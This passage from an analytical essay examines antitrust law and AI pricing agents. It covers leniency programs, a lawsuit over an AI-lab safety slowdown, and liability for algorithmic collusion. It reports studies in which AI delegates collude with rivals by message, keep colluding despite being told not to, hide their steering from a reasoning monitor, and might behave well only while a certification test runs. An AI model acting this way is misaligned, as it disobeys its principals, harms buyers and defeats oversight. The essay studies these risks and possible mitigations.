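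The evidence fits this argument but doesn't test it directly. In the laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, leniency deterred cartels mainly through distrust. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most. Constrained maximizers would be in much the same position even with a leniency program. In a companion experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), leniency again prevented many cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. That is what one would expect if leniency weeds out the groups whose members don't trust one another.

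Leniency also seems to work on real cartels. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of American cartels rose after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level, as if the program had first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But his data came only from cartels that prosecutors found. Cartels whose members never betray one another are the most likely to be missing from it, so his results can't show how well leniency works against the most loyal members.

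In the 2012 experiment, paying members who reported their cartel brought prices down to the competitive level. Such rewards might tempt a constrained maximizer less than they tempted the human subjects. The rewards would also have to be smaller than the resulting fines. Otherwise two sellers loyal to each other could form a cartel, agree that one would report the other, and share the profit.

Leniency will probably survive loyal delegates for a more practical reason. The delegate sets the price, but the firm's managers and lawyers decide whether to confess. Even a delegate that would never betray its partner can't stop its own firm from calling the Justice Department. To be safe from each other, two firms would have to let their delegates decide whether to confess as well, and it is hard to imagine a firm's lawyers agreeing. However, managers can confess only to collusion they know about.

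### The suit over an AI slowdown

Each AI company might prefer to develop AI more slowly and safely, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing development.

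On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would if they competed.

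The plaintiffs complain that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

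Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company didn't need to wait for one. Stan reports that the complaint uses both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this, a company that openly asks whether a safety agreement is legal will look guiltier than one that makes the agreement quietly.

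It isn't clear that the companies agreed to anything definite. Felstead, writing before the suit, thought that a pause each lab chose independently under public pressure would raise little legal concern, while a formal pact to stop developing products might be illegal per se. He also describes an option between these two, in which each lab contracts with the same outside auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, but a failed test at one lab would still hold back the others' products.

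A lab that wants its pause to work needs rivals to make commitments, report their test results, submit to checks and face penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would help to prove an illegal agreement. A price-fixing cartel needs them too, so a prosecutor who sees only the commitments and the checks can't tell what they are for.

Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the risks could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers.

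### Should safety agreements be exempt?

Unlike ordinary price fixing, a slowdown could help many outsiders while hurting others. Subscribers would get slower progress for their money, but if the danger is real, everyone would be safer, including the subscribers. In the earlier pollution example, the two sellers' cartel did more good than harm overall, but it would still be illegal under the per se rule. The law forbids too much in that case, at least if nobody else will reduce the damage.

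Supporters of an exemption for AI companies argue that nobody else will act. Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors without making the world much safer. Felstead adds that the law can discourage cooperation that courts would eventually allow. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, whatever the federal government promises. Some senators were persuaded. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. Congress had not enacted one when the subscribers sued.

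Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies mostly distrust the companies asking for it. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the request a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

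One can oppose the exemption without doubting anyone's sincerity. In the polluting market, suppose the government taxes each unit at 30. If one seller makes 30 units, the other earns 900 by making 30 and 800 by making 40. If one seller makes 40, the other earns 600 by making 30 and 400 by making 40. Each seller therefore does better by making 30 whatever the other does, without any agreement. Output falls to 60 units, as it would under the cartel, but the public collects 1,800 in tax and the sellers don't profit from the cut. A legal limit on AI development that bound every company would have a similar advantage. Felstead considers such a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring, but he thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

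The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

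Much of that work needs no exemption in principle. Labs that test each other's models or warn each other about accidents are more like the carmakers with their battery plant, because none of them has to sell less. An agreement on when to release products is harder to justify, because the companies may profit from the delay and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger. If Congress won't set the pace itself, the most defensible option is a narrow exemption that doesn't cover prices, requires the companies to publish their terms, and has someone else decide when a pause begins and ends.

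### Obeying when nobody would find out

Stucke reports no consensus on whether price fixing is immoral. Some judges and officials condemn it in moral terms. Others think it is wrong only because the law forbids it, and a few think the antitrust laws themselves are immoral. He argues that penalties would deter more people, at a lower cost to society, if people also felt price fixing was wrong.

A mutual-advantage contractarian can account for some of that feeling. All ten groups gained from a general ban on cartels. A group whose delegate is a constrained maximizer therefore has a reason to obey the ban even when nobody would detect a breach, as long as it expects the others to obey too. Penalties help create that expectation, so they matter even to a group that would never cheat. Without them, it might reasonably suspect that everyone else was cheating.

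But a cartel is also a mutually beneficial joint strategy, and a constrained maximizer can't keep to both. If it joins the cartel, it is loyal to one partner and exploits the other nine groups. Gauthier's reason not to exploit them is that they may recognize what kind of agent it is and stop cooperating with it. This reason is weak if they can't see its code or have to keep dealing with it. It doesn't apply to a firm whose owners buy very little, or to the cartel in prison phone calls. Only the penalties restrain these firms, unless they care about something besides their own advantage.

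The contractarian's reason to obey also applies in some cases where a firm believes its agreement is harmless. The members of any cartel can tell themselves that their market is special, so a ban that let each firm judge its own case would do little. A company that wants to slow down jointly with its competitors for safety's sake therefore has reason to ask for permission first. If the government refuses and the danger is as great as the company believes, the argument from mutual advantage probably favors the slowdown, since nobody would gain from following a rule that led to catastrophe. But the company judging the danger also stands to profit from the slowdown.

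## Collusion by AI agents when no person agreed to anything

Managers who want their company to slow down jointly with its rivals know what they are planning and can ask for permission first, but managers whose AI delegate sets prices may not know there is anything to ask permission for. Their delegate might have exchanged promises with a rival's delegate, or it might have matched the rival's price increases without sending a message. The two sellers' buyers lose 1,400 per period either way, but whether anyone has broken the law depends mostly on how the delegates reached the price.

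### Why courts require an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to competitors who have agreed on something, and American courts usually hold that tacit collusion is not enough. In the 1960s, the legal scholars Donald Turner and Richard Posner debated whether it should be enough. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, points out that they disagreed more about the consequences of a ban than about the word "agreement". Posner compared a seller that raises its price to someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without saying so, and a rival that matches the price does the same. Turner granted that actions can signify agreement, but he thought sellers with few rivals can't avoid considering how the others will react, so a court would have nothing sensible to order them to do instead.

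Courts have mostly followed Turner. Four filling stations on Martha's Vineyard faced a lawsuit over prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The stations asked whether they should "not post their prices", and the court sided with them. Hiding the prices would have hurt drivers, and ordering the stations to charge less would have made the court a price regulator. Courts also worry about punishing firms whose prices rose together for an innocent reason, such as a higher wholesale price.

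A plaintiff whose only evidence is parallel prices therefore needs "plus factors", which are further signs of an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy. A private announcement can be enough to show an agreement. A Washington realtor once told his competitors over dinner that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 percent and didn't care what they did. Several followed, and a court found an agreement although nobody had promised anything. Sethi argues that courts can act in such cases because they can forbid the announcement without controlling prices or hiding them from customers.

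### People agree and software carries it out

The law is clearest when people make the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing poster prices on Amazon with other sellers, using a pricing algorithm. Sellers in such cases are liable for ordinary price fixing, and the people who made the deal can go to prison. In a related British case, the competition authority fined one poster seller in 2016 but did not fine another, which had reported the agreement.

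A manager who tells a delegate to find competitors willing to keep prices up is in much the same position as Topkins. Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that it makes no difference whether an executive used "someone or something" to carry out the scheme.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly about proof, since sellers who have programmed their software may never need to meet again. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* adds that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because the 2015 case ended in a plea.

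### Rivals that use the same pricing tool

Suppose ten hotels subscribe to the same pricing service, and their managers never speak to each other. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the service as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. A plaintiff has to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves and not just each hotel's purchase of the software. If there is a rim, both the hotels and the service can be liable for price fixing.

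Two appeals courts have ruled on such cases, both involving software from Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over casino-hotels in Las Vegas. As Sethi describes the ruling, competitors that all subscribe to one recommendation service are only behaving in parallel. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a suit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

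The main difference seems to be the data. The Atlantic City guests allege, but have yet to prove, that the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into Cendyn's software, which pooled them to recommend room rates. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the case also turned on allegations that each hotel understood its competitors were doing the same and that the hotels followed the recommendations at a very high rate, which the complaint puts at 90 percent. The complaint also says that the hotels used to keep rooms cheap to attract gamblers, which makes the higher rates look like a change of strategy. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can go ahead if competitors allegedly pooled confidential data, and fail if they didn't.

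Pooled data was also central to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that landlords set rents within 5 percent of the recommendation more than 85 percent of the time, and that a property manager who rejected a recommendation had to give a reason for a RealPage adviser to review. RealPage settled in November 2025. According to Glad, the main terms are that RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage can still recommend rents. The department has since proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and a group of state attorneys general is continuing its own case against RealPage and three landlords.

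Sethi objects to making so much depend on confidential data. A vendor that serves most landlords in a city has a reason to recommend high rents whatever data it uses, because its clients would earn less if they competed hard with each other.

Some states have passed laws about shared algorithms. Since January 2026, California has forbidden firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes antitrust suits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law covers only housing, and bars landlords from setting rents with software that recommends them by collecting and analyzing several owners' data. RealPage sued over New York's law, arguing that it could apply even to Microsoft Excel.

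A general-purpose language model could also become a hub. Glad imagines two competitors that give the same model confidential data about their prices or capacity and follow its recommendations. If each firm understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations, he thinks that might be enough to show an agreement. Firms that share no data but whose delegates run on the same model are probably safe under the present approach, even though those delegates may be able to predict one another well enough to collude.

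Firms have little official guidance on their legal position. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones. The FTC listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics. The agencies were still working on the revision in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) published antitrust experts' requests for clarity about pricing tools that use several rivals' non-public data.

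### Delegates that agree by message

Suppose a hotel manager tells an AI delegate to maximize profit. It emails the delegate for the hotel across the street, and they agree that neither will offer a room for less than $150. Neither manager finds out. Delegates have made deals like this in the Vending-Bench simulation, but how a court would treat one in a real market is unsettled.

The emails would be strong evidence of an agreement, but the harder question is whether it was the hotels' agreement. Contract law helps somewhat, because nearly every American state has adopted a statute under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. A hotel that relies on its delegate to make binding deals with guests and suppliers would have trouble arguing that the same delegate can't make an agreement with a competitor.

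Firms are also liable for much of what their employees do at work, sometimes even when the employees disobey. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction under the Sherman Act because a purchasing agent had threatened to stop buying from a supplier as part of a boycott, even though his manager had told him not to. A delegate isn't legally an employee, but calling it a tool would do little to help the hotel, since firms are normally responsible for how they use their tools. The hotel might therefore still be liable if its delegate colludes after being told not to.

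The European Commission takes a similar view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It treats an algorithm as being under the firm's control, as an employee is, so a firm can't escape liability by saying the algorithm set the price. The European Court of Justice has been more lenient about independent contractors. In a 2016 case about bids to supply food to Latvian schools, it held that a firm is liable for a contractor's collusion only if the firm controlled the contractor, knew about the collusion, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Now that researchers have published several experiments in which profit-seeking delegates formed cartels, a firm would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one.

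Prosecutors would find it harder to convict the managers. Glad says that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to the system and rely on it, and depends on what people knew and did. A manager who reads the emails and leaves the price at $150 has probably joined the agreement. A manager who never read them may have been careless, but carelessness isn't a crime under the Sherman Act. Managers therefore have a reason not to read the emails, unless the firm's own liability is large enough to make them check. It is unclear whether the company that built the model would share the blame, since it may not know that the two hotels use it.

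Collusion by email should be easier to discover than collusion in person. Glad expects automated pricing to leave more records, and many engineers and product managers may see them. These employees also have a financial reason to report what they find. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid rigging in online used-car auctions.

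### High prices without a message

If the hotels' delegates reach $150 just by watching each other's prices, probably nobody is liable in the United States. The filling stations have the same defense, and courts have not made an exception for software that learned to raise prices by itself.

The law is less clear when a firm deliberately builds an algorithm to draw its rivals into higher prices. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon did this with Project Nessie, a program that predicted whether the store with the lowest price would follow an increase, raised Amazon's price if so, and reversed the increase if the store didn't follow. The commission says this earned Amazon more than $1 billion. A court let the claim proceed, but as Sethi explains, it treated Nessie as something Amazon did alone. The commission can challenge such conduct under its own statute if it shows anticompetitive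 intent, but private plaintiffs can't sue under that statute.

Delegates that read each other's code are harder to classify. They don't need to exchange emails, but a seller does more than post a price when it shows its rival a program that makes 30 units only if the rival's program will too. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter demanding that they raise ticket prices at competing cinemas. The letter named all the distributors, so each knew the others had received the same demand. The Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation, knowing that it called for joint action, could be enough for a conspiracy. A court could treat the seller's program as an invitation and the rival's matching program as an acceptance. The argument for a conspiracy would be weaker if the rival's delegate had only worked out the program's rule from past prices.

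### Three proposals and their problems

Sethi wants courts to treat algorithmic tacit collusion as an agreement under existing law. He argues that software removes both traditional obstacles, because courts can find out how an algorithm responds to rivals and can order a firm to delete or retrain it without setting prices themselves. For an algorithm with fixed rules, experts would read the code. For one that learned its strategy, they would run a copy in a simulated market and see whether it punishes price cuts. For a shared pricing service, they would check whether its subscribers' prices rise as more competitors sign up.

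Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, raised the best-known objection. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may watch a competitor's prices and respond, it seems arbitrary to forbid software from doing the same. Sethi answers that a court can inspect an algorithm and replace it, but can't read Bob's mind or order him to think differently.

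That is a good answer in principle, but his tests may not separate collusion from competition well. He treats a rule that ties a firm's price to a rival's as plainly collusive. Yet, as Tran and Yu point out, a seller interested only in today's profit would also follow a rival's price cut part of the way. The simulation test could instead miss collusion. Most of the untrained language-model agents in Tran and Yu's experiments didn't punish price cuts, so they would have passed however high their prices were. The test for shared services could also mislead, since a tourist boom may lead hotels both to buy more pricing software and to charge more.

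The economist Joseph Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties, such as rewarding a rival's high prices and punishing its low ones. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that a firm used a banned algorithm. Harrington believes, in a passage Sethi quotes, that the properties that promote collusion "seem quite distinct" from those that make pricing more efficient. If so, the ban would do little harm to honest firms. But a ban on certain responses to rivals' prices would not cover a delegate that charges a fixed high markup and ignores its rivals, as one of Tran and Yu's trained models learned to do.

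A language model's pricing strategy also isn't written in any line of code. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers steered DeepSeek-R1 agents toward extreme collusion or strong competition. Another language model that read the agents' written reasoning couldn't tell which way they had been steered. The agents also tended to collude even when the researchers told them not to. The paper concludes that before firms let an agent make market decisions, they should have to test its behavior in representative markets and show that it competes.

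Critics of certification can object that collusion in a simple simulated market proves little about real markets. The paper argues that real markets should make collusion easier because they have stable competitors and predictable demand. The evidence so far is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents charged less when one was impatient or couldn't see the other's past prices, and real competitors often differ in these ways.

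A certificate might also be weak evidence of how the agent behaves later. Agents in Vending-Bench often recognized that they were in a simulation, and an agent that notices a certification test may compete only until it passes. Small changes in a firm's instructions can also raise prices, so a certificate would have to cover both the model and its instructions, and the firm would need a new certificate whenever it changed the instructions. Large firms could afford repeated certification more easily than small ones, which might leave buyers with fewer sellers to choose from.

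### A rule for refusing

Developers could also build delegates that refuse to collude. A suitable rule would be to cooperate only if outsiders, mainly the competitors' customers, suppliers or workers, fare no worse than they would if the delegates chose independently. This rule lets two bakers share a van but doesn't let the two sellers make 30 units each.

To follow this rule in everyday pricing, a delegate needs only an estimate of demand and its own principal's costs, which it knows. It can then treat its rivals' output as given and choose whatever earns the most today, without trying to influence what they do next. A court usually knows less about the sellers' costs. If it sees 60 units on the market at a price of 80, it may be looking at a cartel of sellers whose cost is 20 per unit or at honest competition between sellers whose cost is 50.

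When a rival proposes a joint project, the delegate also has to predict what would happen without it. Suppose the two sellers could cut their cost from 20 to 8 by sharing a technology. If they still choose their output separately, each makes 44 units, the price falls from 60 to 52, and each earns 1,936. The project then passes the test and earns them more than the original cartel. If they also choose their output jointly, the price rises to 74 and the delegate should refuse. No cost saving could make joint control of output pass the test in this market, because the sellers would charge 70 even if production were free.

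The rule is too strict for some purposes. A trade union's delegate could never bargain for higher wages if it applied the rule to employers. In the polluting market, the rule would block a cut in output that helps the neighbors, because it hurts buyers. Someone has to decide which outsiders count and when a gain to one group can excuse a loss to another, and it shouldn't be a profit-seeking firm.

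### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Telling agents to follow the rule may not be enough, since the DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded despite instructions. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a written warning with two measures that change the market itself. Garra put DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-seller market from Fish and colleagues and used both sets of instructions from that study, one stressing profitability and the other stressing that lower prices increase sales.

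The warning told the agents that someone was monitoring the market. The penalty reduced an agent's profit when the agent kept its price above the competitive level, but the agents saw only the lower profit, not the penalty formula. The last measure added a third seller that set random prices around $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. With the third seller, the competitive price is about $1.38. The collusion index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Garra ran each combination seven times.

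| Measure | Price with profit wording | Runs above competitive price | Collusion index | Price with undercutting wording | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | 0.57 | $1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | 0.24 | $1.45 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | 0.08 | $1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | −0.37 | $1.29 | −0.57 |

With the profit wording and no measure in place, buyers lost about $23 per period compared with competition, based on the standard formula applied to the average price. The warning reduced the loss to about $10 and the penalty to about $3. With the undercutting wording, prices were already below the competitive level and both measures raised them slightly, but seven runs are too few to rule out chance.

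The penalty worked well partly because the simulated authority knew the competitive price exactly. A real authority would have to estimate it, and might penalize honest sellers whose costs had risen. Adding the third seller required the same knowledge, because its random prices were centered on the old competitive price. Its presence lowered prices further than ordinary competition would explain, since the agents ended up charging less than their own interest called for. But a government can't easily add a seller to every market.

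### Would a firm choose a delegate that refuses?

In the two-seller market, a delegate that refuses to collude does not put its firm at a disadvantage, even if the rival's delegate is willing. The rival's delegate recognizes that it has no partner and makes 40 units, so both firms forgo the cartel's extra 200 and neither falls behind. If the rival's delegate instead holds its output to 30 out of habit, the refusing delegate makes 40 and earns 2,000.

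One refusal can also protect buyers in a larger market. Suppose three sellers face the same demand and costs. In a full cartel, each would make 20 units and earn 1,200. If one seller's delegate refuses and the other two still collude, those two earn 800 each, less than the 900 they would earn by competing, so they have no reason to continue. The price then falls from 80 to 50, and the buyers' surplus rises from 1,800 to 4,050. The refusing delegate's principal earns 300 less than in the full cartel. If sellers set prices for differing products instead of choosing quantities, the other two might still gain by colluding, but the refusing seller would usually profit from their high prices.

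Still, a firm that cares only about profit won't give up 200 or 300 per period unless it expects a penalty at least that large. An ordinary profit-seeking delegate could also avoid collusion by subtracting the expected penalty from its profits, but it might underestimate the chance of getting caught, or decide that a silent arrangement doesn't count as collusion. A delegate that refuses to collude doesn't have to make that calculation, which is valuable to a firm liable for deals its managers never see.

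Whether a firm is liable for its delegate's agreements therefore matters more than whether a manager approved them. If courts excuse firms that didn't know, a firm does best with a delegate that colludes without telling it. If courts hold those firms liable, buying a delegate that refuses to collude is a sensible precaution, at least against collusion through messages. Where delegates can lawfully raise prices without exchanging messages, liability gives a firm no reason to buy a delegate that refuses, and refusal will depend on developers making it the default or buyers insisting on it.
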